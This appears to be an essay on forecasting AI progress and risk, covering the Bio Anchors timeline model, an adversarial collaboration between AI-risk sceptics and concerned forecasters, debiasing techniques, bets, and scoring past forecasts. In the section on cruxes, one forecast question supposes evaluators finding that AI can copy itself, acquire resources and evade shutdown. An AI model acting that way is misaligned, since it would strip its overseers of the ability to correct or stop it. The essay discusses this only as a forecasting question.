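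The rule applies equally to people who are sure of disaster. Someone at 99.99% has to think there is less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%. Carlsmith once overheard someone worried about AI say that he would accept experimental evidence as a reason to worry more, but only abstract arguments as a reason to worry less. This breaks the rule, because if an experimental result would raise his estimate of disaster, not finding that result has to lower it.

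Many people have had reason to try this check in the past two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. Repeated surprises in one direction don't prove bad reasoning, since one unexpected speed-up could have caused them all. But anyone who has brought their date forward after each of the last five releases, and expects to do so again after the next, should bring it forward now.

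### How one input moved Bio Anchors by decades

In 2020 Cotra published a model of AI timelines known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of a human brain. She then estimated how fast the available computation was growing and when it would be enough, which gave a forecast centred on the 2050s.

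Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the model six years later and finds that most of it held up remarkably well. Critics had attacked its biological comparisons, including one that counted all the computation in the brains of every animal that ever lived. But the extreme comparisons roughly cancelled out, and removing them barely changes the forecast. Cotra also came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would become cheaper.

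The large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra's figure amounted to a gain of about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later measured about 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Later research showed that progress is far slower on easy tasks like this one, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on the hardest tasks. Cotra also assumed a slower rate than the paper's because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative system than on a narrow benchmark.

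Growth compounds, so a difference in the yearly rate has a large effect. According to the review, the model covers about a trillionfold increase (twelve orders of magnitude) in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for how efficiently programmers can use it. A simplified calculation that assumes constant growth shows how much each correction matters.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
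|---|---|---|
| As in the original forecast | 3.6 times | 22 |
| With the AlexNet rate left as published | 4.7 times | 18 |
| With algorithmic progress at 200% a year | 8.3 times | 13 |
| With all the measured rates | 10.7 times | 12 |

The full model is more complicated and gave later dates. When John Crox put the measured rates into a version Tom Davidson published in 2023, its predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The measured rates are facts about the past few years, but the new date is still a forecast. It agrees with many other forecasts made in 2026, though they could all be wrong.

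Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model, even though it could move the answer by decades. A forecaster can find where more research would help most by running a sensitivity analysis, which varies each input across its plausible range to see how far the result moves. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered and let readers change them, yet the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for key inputs that should have been ranges.

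The date the model forecast was almost certainly too late. Many of its critics had concluded from its uncertainty that there was nothing to worry about, but an uncertain forecast can be too late as easily as too early.

### Whether social pressure set the date

A commenter on the review suggested instead that social pressure may have more or less fixed the answer in advance. In that case, if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter saw this as the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not dishonesty, and thought it might also explain Carlsmith's 5%.

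The main evidence was that Cotra and Carlsmith both later revised their estimates in the same direction as opinion around them. That is weak evidence by itself, because honest people who learned the same facts as everyone else would have moved the same way. It is somewhat stronger for Cotra, who said her revision came mostly from further thought and conversation, not from events. But both revised their views before ChatGPT's release caused the largest shift in opinion.

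Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe the charge less. The AlexNet paper was essentially the only suitable study at the time, so Cotra had little choice of figure. Even if she had adjusted its rate in the other direction, he said, her date would still have been far too late. The simplified calculation partly supports him. Leaving the published rate alone makes the date about four years earlier, and correcting it to what later researchers measured makes it another five years earlier. Bias could have affected her adjustment to the published rate, but she had no way of knowing what later researchers would measure.

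The commenter answered this well by pointing out that when Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So in 2020 there were other reasonable ways to get an earlier date. This shows that she could have adjusted the answer, but it doesn't show that she did.

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, makes the broader accusation that Open Philanthropy, where both Cotra and Carlsmith worked, arrived at its timelines by invalid reasoning, let those timelines control its funding, and promoted them at the expense of views he considers saner. In a reply to the post, someone recalls a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude AI was important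 to get involved in and miss the danger. This recollection doesn't show that anyone altered a number, but if it is accurate, outsiders heard less support for short timelines than there was in private, which could have made a date in the 2050s sound more reasonable than it was.

The commenter who made the original charge admitted that it is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". A forecaster can make the charge easier to test by publishing the inputs, with a reason for each, before running the model, and then recording every change made after seeing the date the model gives. Readers can then see whether the changes all bring the date closer to what colleagues already believe.

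## Testing your judgement against people who disagree

Colleagues who share a forecaster's views have little reason to question a predicted date for human-level AI. Someone who thinks the date is absurd will look for the forecast's weakest input, and may find it in an afternoon. Such critics aren't always available or patient, so it makes sense to start by looking for weak inputs yourself.

### Considering the opposite

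Psychologists call the simplest method "consider the opposite". You ask whether you would have judged a piece of evidence the same way if it had supported the opposite conclusion. Suppose the translator reads that a machine lost a blind trial to human translators, and finds the trial convincing. She should imagine that the machine had won, with the same readers and the same two novels. If she would then have objected that two novels prove very little, that objection applies to the real trial too.

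*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments on the method, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they check a first impression of someone's personality. The researchers either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In both experiments, this corrected more bias than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. That makes sense if biased people mostly believe they are already being fair, because considering the opposite gives them something new to do and a reminder to be fair doesn't.

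Later experiments mostly support the method. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, call it widely successful. For example, people who listed reasons why their answers to trivia questions might be wrong became less overconfident. But psychologists disagree about why it works. People may average two possibilities, or feel less certain and move toward the middle, or judge each outcome by how easily they can imagine it. None of these guarantees a better answer. Someone who rightly gives a claim a credence of 0.95 could drift to 0.7 just by feeling less sure. It is safer to use the exercise to find specific objections, and to change the credence only if one of them holds up.

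The effect can also be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high initial figure rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 on average if they considered the opposite and 6.21 if they didn't. Their ratings of its service hardly differed. Even the difference for costs is statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that considering the opposite can't make things worse.

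The opposing view you consider also has to be believable. Axt and To describe an experiment on people's judgements about whether a taste for risk predicts success as a firefighter. Considering an alternative helped only when people found it plausible. So someone who thinks human-level AI is a fantasy will get little from imagining that it arrives next year. They could start by imagining a system that does an accountant's whole job but writes terrible novels.

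Imagining an opponent is trickier, because it can help with estimates but backfire on questions of opinion. People guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano more accurately when they averaged their own guess with that of an imagined person who disagreed. But in three preregistered experiments with 2,734 people, those who took the perspective of someone with the opposing view became less receptive to that view, apparently because they came up with arguments that clashed with their own values. The translator should ask what evidence would persuade someone who loves novels as much as she does, rather than try to think like a technology investor.

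### A line of retreat

Some possibilities are so unpleasant that people can't consider them calmly. Yudkowsky advises leaving yourself a line of retreat. Before you judge whether a feared claim is true, you suppose that it is and plan how you would live. His example is losing a job, which is more frightening to someone who has never worked out how long their savings would last or looked at what other work there is. After doing both, they are better able to judge whether they will keep the job.

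The translator might suppose that publishers stop paying for translations in 2030. She works out that she could live on her savings for fourteen months, or for three years if she rented out a room, and that she would go on translating poems for friends. She can plan for this without believing it will happen. She should also plan for her hopes not coming true, so she asks what care her father would need over the next ten years if no cure came.

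The evidence for this technique is much thinner than for considering the opposite. Yudkowsky relies mainly on everyday experience and on the finding that people adapt to disasters, such as becoming paralysed, better than they expect to. The closest experiments test self-affirmation, usually by having people write about something they value before they face threatening information. Researchers consistently found that this had little effect on political attitudes and factual beliefs. But self-affirmation bolsters a person's general self-image, while a line of retreat deals with the particular loss they fear, so these results don't settle whether a line of retreat works.

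It could also do harm. If people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine it, a detailed plan for life after publishing may make the end of publishing seem more likely. The translator can limit this by planning for both futures in about the same detail and writing down her credence before and after. A large change would be suspicious, since planning wouldn't have taught her anything about machines.

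### What a crux is

A real opponent knows things you don't, but two people can argue for years about whether human-level AI will arrive by some date in the 2030s without learning who is right. They make faster progress by looking for a crux, a smaller question whose answer would change at least one person's mind about the larger one.

Suppose the translator thinks there is a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and her nephew, a programmer, thinks there is a 70% chance. They test their views on whether, by the end of 2028, AI will complete month-long office assignments at least half the time. She thinks this is 40% likely, and would raise her 2035 estimate to 45% if it happened and lower it to about 12% if it didn't. He thinks it is 80% likely, and would raise his estimate to 75% if it happened and lower it to 50% if it didn't. Either result would narrow their disagreement, which is now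 45 percentage points, to 30 points if AI succeeds and about 38 if it fails.

Many of the topics people most like to argue about turn out not to be cruxes. For example, if seeing next month's chatbot wouldn't change either person's forecast, they can stop arguing about it.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what would settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in April and May 2023 on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that would leave the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

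The institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. It recruited eleven sceptics from its 2022 forecasting tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and they had mostly explained their reasoning well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The institute also recruited eleven people it expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31.

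Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's view and think of cruxes. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into precise questions, most of which would be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes per question on 33 of them and about an hour per question on four.

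To value a crux, the researchers calculated how much of a person's uncertainty its answer should remove on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux, the value of the information is:

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))]

In one of their examples, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened should remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, yet this would be one of the better questions for the concerned group.

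The table gives median forecasts for some of the questions. Before considering any of them, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
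| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

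Economic growth, which people often bring up in arguments about AI, had no value as a crux for the median member of either group. Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but wouldn't change it if the safety researchers became calmer. This may be deference, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for a good reason.

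One of the best questions for bringing the groups closer together was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Not all of this change came from argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited a point about evidence, the rate at which other species had died out after humans appeared. Excluding one sceptic who was correcting a typing error, five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The sceptics' average fell, even though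 their median rose.

### Who has to prove what

When the institute asked for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, while the concerned group said that survival would require many things to go right. Any outcome looks unlikely if you describe it as a long series of steps, so each group had made the other's prediction look improbable. In an invented example, if extinction requires five steps with a probability of 0.3 each, the risk is about 0.2%. If survival requires five safeguards to hold, each with a probability of 0.95, the risk is about 23%. These figures are close to the two groups' actual estimates.

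Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups understood each other, because each could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the point about survival, which the concerned group had put first. That point was about which side had the burden of proof, and it may be the only argument the sceptics didn't understand.

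One reader pointed out that nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that killed everyone, so sceptics can appeal to history. People who expect a break with history need a theory of why it will happen, which may be why the concerned group relied more on long theoretical arguments. Another reader agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that an argument that can't persuade people with an excellent forecasting record probably isn't good enough. This reader also suspected that the concerned group had more to lose, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

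The reply is a good reason to distrust a confident prediction of disaster, but a weaker reason to believe 0.1%, because most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. The two groups also started from different base rates, which more debate doesn't fix. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out when a more intelligent species arrived.

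### What the stalemate means for arguments about progress

The participants were well informed and paid for their time, and most were satisfied with their opponents, yet they barely changed their views. This suggests that a casual conversation is even less likely to change an opponent's mind. But the institute had selected people for their strong disagreement, and it had no comparison group that skipped the debates, so we can't tell how much difference the debates made. There was also a mathematical limit on how far the cruxes could be expected to move sceptics. By the rule that Carlsmith applied to the probability of doom, a sceptic at 0.1% can expect at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%.

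People new to the subject move much further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports a survey at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject tended to move more. They may have learned a lot, or they may have given one evening's arguments too much weight because they had heard few others. Surveying them again a year later would help show which explanation is right.

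Adversarial collaborations between scholars also often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of that last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is useful even if nobody concedes.

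The 2023 project was about risk, so its results don't rule out settling disagreements about AI progress. The two groups agreed about much of that progress. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics were more confident than the concerned group about novel mathematics. The two groups differed over how soon AI would go far beyond that level. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

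A later pilot study by METR and the institute found a much better crux about progress. It asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed for a two-year period before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming tests had shown that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the gap.

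The choice of test mattered a great deal. Both groups thought that beating people at *day-long* research tasks would tell them little, because many of them already expected it by 2027. There were few participants, and they were reacting to imagined results, so they might react differently to real ones. In the pilot, the groups also disagreed again about AI's consequences. The superforecasters gave each of four extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, a probability below 0.5%, while the experts gave each one above 18%. Supposing that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, didn't close the gap.

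### Bets

People who say they are nearly certain in a debate become more careful when they could lose money by being wrong. If someone says there is a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2030 but refuses an even-odds bet, it is fair to ask why. They may dislike gambling or distrust the other person, so a refusal doesn't prove that they are insincere. Betting doesn't make anyone's judgement accurate either. Axt and To found only weak evidence that financial incentives reduce bias, particularly on hard questions where people don't know the right method.

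The economist Bryan Caplan made one of the clearest bets against AI progress. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labour economics midterm. In early 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, that AI would keep doing badly on his exams. Barnett would win if an AI of his choice got at least an A− on five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. The AI would have one attempt at each, and Caplan would mark its answers.

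Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that this would have been the fourth-highest mark in Caplan's class. Barnett tried to copy Caplan's fussy marking in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and also gave it an A. Caplan wondered whether the model had seen the answers on his blog, so he tried an exam from a new course. GPT-4 got the top mark, and Caplan wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that "this is the real deal".

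The terms call for six exams, but those two results effectively lost him the bet almost six years early. His verdict is convincing because he graded the exams with his own money and a record of 24 straight wins at stake. His base rate may even have been right, but it was about whether technologies live up to their publicity, and a technology can disappoint investors and still get an A in economics.

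The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a longer bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Some tasks look much easier after the results of 2026 than they did when Marcus and Brundage made the bet, such as learning a new video game or turning written proofs into code that a computer can check. Others, such as writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, depend on the judges' taste. The experiments on AI labels suggest that these judges should read the scripts without knowing who wrote them.

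Bets work badly when the event that wins the bet might also make the money useless. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect, and someone who expects it to make everything almost free won't care about the winnings. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2035, but that a dollar would then be worth only a fifth as much to them. Winning $100 would be worth $20 to them, so they should risk no more than about $13 for it (0.4 × 20 = 0.6 × 13.3). An observer who took those odds at face value would think the person saw only a 12% chance.

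One remedy is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. This way Yudkowsky doesn't have to collect after the world ends, but the bet is also a loan at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. A person might accept those terms because they wanted to borrow money.

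People can also bet on milestones that should come while money still matters. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur before 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the milestones included scoring above 80% on every part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and training a model on hardware worth $1 billion. Barnett was betting on slower progress here, though he later bet on fast progress against Caplan. He and Besiroglu conceded and paid early. One winner promised to spend the money on AI safety research, and asked for the option to return it if the state of the world unexpectedly improved.

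## Scoring past forecasts to find your own bias

Caplan learned from one bet that he had expected too little of AI, but one result can't show whether someone usually makes that mistake. Several dozen forecasts can show this, provided the person wrote down each probability before knowing the answer and also counts the embarrassing forecasts.

Forecasters usually score such a list with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

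Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better.

Suppose someone made ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by a certain date, gave each a probability of 30%, and saw six come true. Their score is (6 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) ÷ 10 = 0.33, which is worse than saying 50% every time. A second person who gave the same ten events 90% each would score (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10, which is also 0.33. The first person expected too little of AI and the second too much, but their scores are the same because squaring the gap between each forecast and its outcome removes the gap's sign.

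The signed error keeps it:

signed error = average forecast − share of events that happened

The first person's signed error is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so they tended to predict too little progress. The second person's is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, so they tended to predict too much. A person needs both the signed error and the Brier score, because someone who gave 90% to five events that never happened and 10% to five that did would have a signed error of zero but a very poor Brier score of 0.81.

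The signed error is meaningful only if "yes" always stands for more progress. A forecast that AI will *still fail* at some task by 2028 has to be reversed before it is averaged with the others, or errors in the same direction will cancel out.

Luck can also produce a result like this. If all ten events had a 30% chance and were independent, six or more would happen about 5% of the time. But AI milestones often share a cause, as the two Millennium Prize proofs of 2026 did, so even an unbiased forecaster would see a run of surprises like this more than 5% of the time. Ten questions about different skills in the same year may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

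It also helps to calculate the signed error separately for each subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. Similarly, one person's forecasts can look unbiased overall but be badly biased on the subject they care about most.

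### Separating a motive from a lack of knowledge

Someone may tend to forecast too little progress because they dread AI or because they haven't followed the field. To tell which, they can compare their errors on questions where they have a stake with their errors on questions where they don't. The translator has a stake in machine translation and in new medicines, but doesn't much care about weather forecasting or warehouse robots. Suppose she made sixty forecasts about AI, with twenty on translation, twenty on medicines and twenty on weather and robots, and a friend with no stake in any of these areas answered the same questions.

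| Questions about | Her average forecast | Share that came true | Her signed error | Her friend's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and translation | 25% | 55% | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Weather and warehouse robots | 30% | 45% | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| New medicines | 45% | 40% | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Her forecasts leaned in the directions that dread and hope would predict, but her friend's leaned in nearly the same way. Compared with the subjects she doesn't care about, she leaned 0.15 further towards predicting too little progress in writing, and 0.20 further towards predicting too much in medicine. Machine writing apparently surprised people in general, and medicine progressed more slowly than other fields. Once her friend's lean is subtracted, dread can explain only 0.05 of her error on writing, and hope can explain none of her error on medicine.

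When two people answer the same questions, the gap between their average signed errors equals the gap between their average forecasts, whatever the outcomes. She could have seen that she was five points below her friend on writing before any result came in. She needs the results only to learn which of them was closer. One weakness remains, which is that her friend may know less about translation than she does, so a small gap could reflect her expertise. Kunda's caffeine study used men as the comparison in the same way and had the same weakness.

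Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment also has a stake in the answer, since it argues that the future lies in superforecasters working with AI. If the superforecasters turn out to have underestimated AI progress much more on that question than on questions about AI and mathematics, a plausible reason would be that the question threatened their status.

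In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that this was probably true then but that AI is close now. He had also doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, until they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He discloses that he has been working with an AI forecasting company. Anyone scoring his forecasts should therefore note when that work began, because it gave him a stake in AI forecasting well, where before he had a stake in human forecasters staying ahead.

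### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which it later recruited the sceptics for its debates on AI risk. The tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

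| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

It is better to compare these averages with 50% than with 100%. Each figure can be treated as the chance the group gave to a result at least this good. Results should beat an unbiased group's expectations about half the time, so its figures would average about 50%. The superforecasters' 9.7% and the experts' 24.6% are both well below that. Subtracting 100% from the averages would give signed errors of −0.90 and −0.75, but all four results happened, and any forecast below certainty has a negative error on an event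 that happened. Four related results are a small sample, though, and the tournament had other questions about AI.

The same forecasters expected too much of climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

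So these forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Motivated reasoning may explain both errors. Hope could have made them expect clean hydrogen too soon, and dread could have made them expect an AI that wins a mathematics medal too late, because such an AI threatens people's self-image. A more mundane explanation could also account for the errors. People who can't tell which technologies will advance fastest will forecast a moderate pace for all of them, which is too slow for the fastest and too fast for the slowest. To choose between the explanations, the institute would need to know how each forecaster felt about AI in 2022.

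The experts expected more progress in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so the tournament gives little reason to trust either group more. Across the questions in their own fields, experts were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

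Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but didn't clearly beat extending the trend. A person scoring their own record can add a column for each rule's forecasts. If the trend column has a better Brier score than their own, their reasons for departing from the trend have made their forecasts less accurate.

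### Experts who kept their distance

Surveys of AI researchers offer another explanation of slow forecasts, one that doesn't involve motive. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Alexander scored their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. He counted six milestones that they had expected too early and six too late, as one would hope to see from people with no bias toward early or late dates.

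Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, the researchers expected a program to beat leading poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey, achieved five more, and the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

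AI researchers as a group are unlikely to have come to dread AI between 2016 and 2022. Alexander suspects that many had no worked-out view and gave whatever wait sounded reasonable. "About six years" suggests a hard but solvable problem, whichever year someone says it in. If the milestone arrives in 2023, that answer looks brilliant if given in 2016 and foolish if given in 2022. Between the surveys, the median date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if forecasters had always kept the same distance, and not at all if they had stuck to their original dates.

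In 2016, when Grace asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every *occupation*, it was 2138. A belief that shifts by 77 years with the wording is too unstable to base much of a worldview on.

You can check your own notes for this habit by recording how many years away you think human-level AI is, as well as the year you predict. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2016 and says "twenty years" today has made their predicted date a decade later, during the fastest progress in the field's history. They should be able to say what they learned that justified the change.

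### Forecasts for 2025

A group that expected human-level AI soon did somewhat better on benchmarks. In an AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for the coming year. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly. If hope, fear or the people around them had made them overrate AI, their forecasts should have been too high. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the actual results.

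| Measure | Figure given to forecasters | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
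| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were too high on software repairs and public concern, too low on cybersecurity, computer tasks and revenue, and almost exactly right on the other two. These errors show no consistent tendency to overrate AI, and the largest error about AI's success in the world was an underestimate of revenue.

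Part of the revenue error came from stale data. The $4.7 billion starting point included a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Fresh figures would have made it $6.4 billion, and tripling that, as the bolder forecasters did with the older number, gives $19.2 billion. Stale data explains perhaps a fifth of the gap. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, and hardly anyone had allowed for that. Forecasters could also give a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, but only 58% of their ranges for revenue did.

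Wishful thinking could more plausibly explain the overestimate of public concern, since people who think AI may end in disaster would like others to notice. Some forecasters expected fears about jobs and safety to make attention spike. But most forecasters probably chose a small round number without much thought, as Epoch AI's reviewer suspects.

You can also calculate a signed error for the survey's yes-or-no questions. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that question was void. The three forecasts averaged about 52%, which gives a signed error of −0.48. Unbiased forecasts could also produce an error this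 large, because if these had been exactly right and the events independent, all three ratings would still have risen about 12% of the time.

The reviewer's own forecast for FrontierMath was too high. In May 2025 he expected models to end the year clearly above 50%, and he thought even 75% would be a reasonable guess. He blames this partly on overreacting to OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the test's release. The other forecasters' median shifted similarly, from about 30% too low before o3 to about 10% too high after it. People who have just discovered that they underestimate progress are likely to overcorrect in the same way.

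### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel started in 2025, so most of its forecasts haven't resolved yet. The early results mostly suggest that the panel underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

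A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of fifteen. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. Counted that way, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already do. The experts still badly misjudged the score they had agreed to forecast, but their miss is weaker evidence about AI's general abilities than a jump from one problem to five suggests.

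LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public on the Millennium Prize Problems question in August and September 2025. The experts' 60% forecast was for 2040. A summary by Bazir gives their forecast for 2030 as 20%, and the event happened within about a year. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so this result alone doesn't show bias. It is stronger evidence when combined with the programming test and the panel's forecasts for METR's time horizons. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and the public expected 3 hours. METR's figure passed 3 hours before the survey closed.

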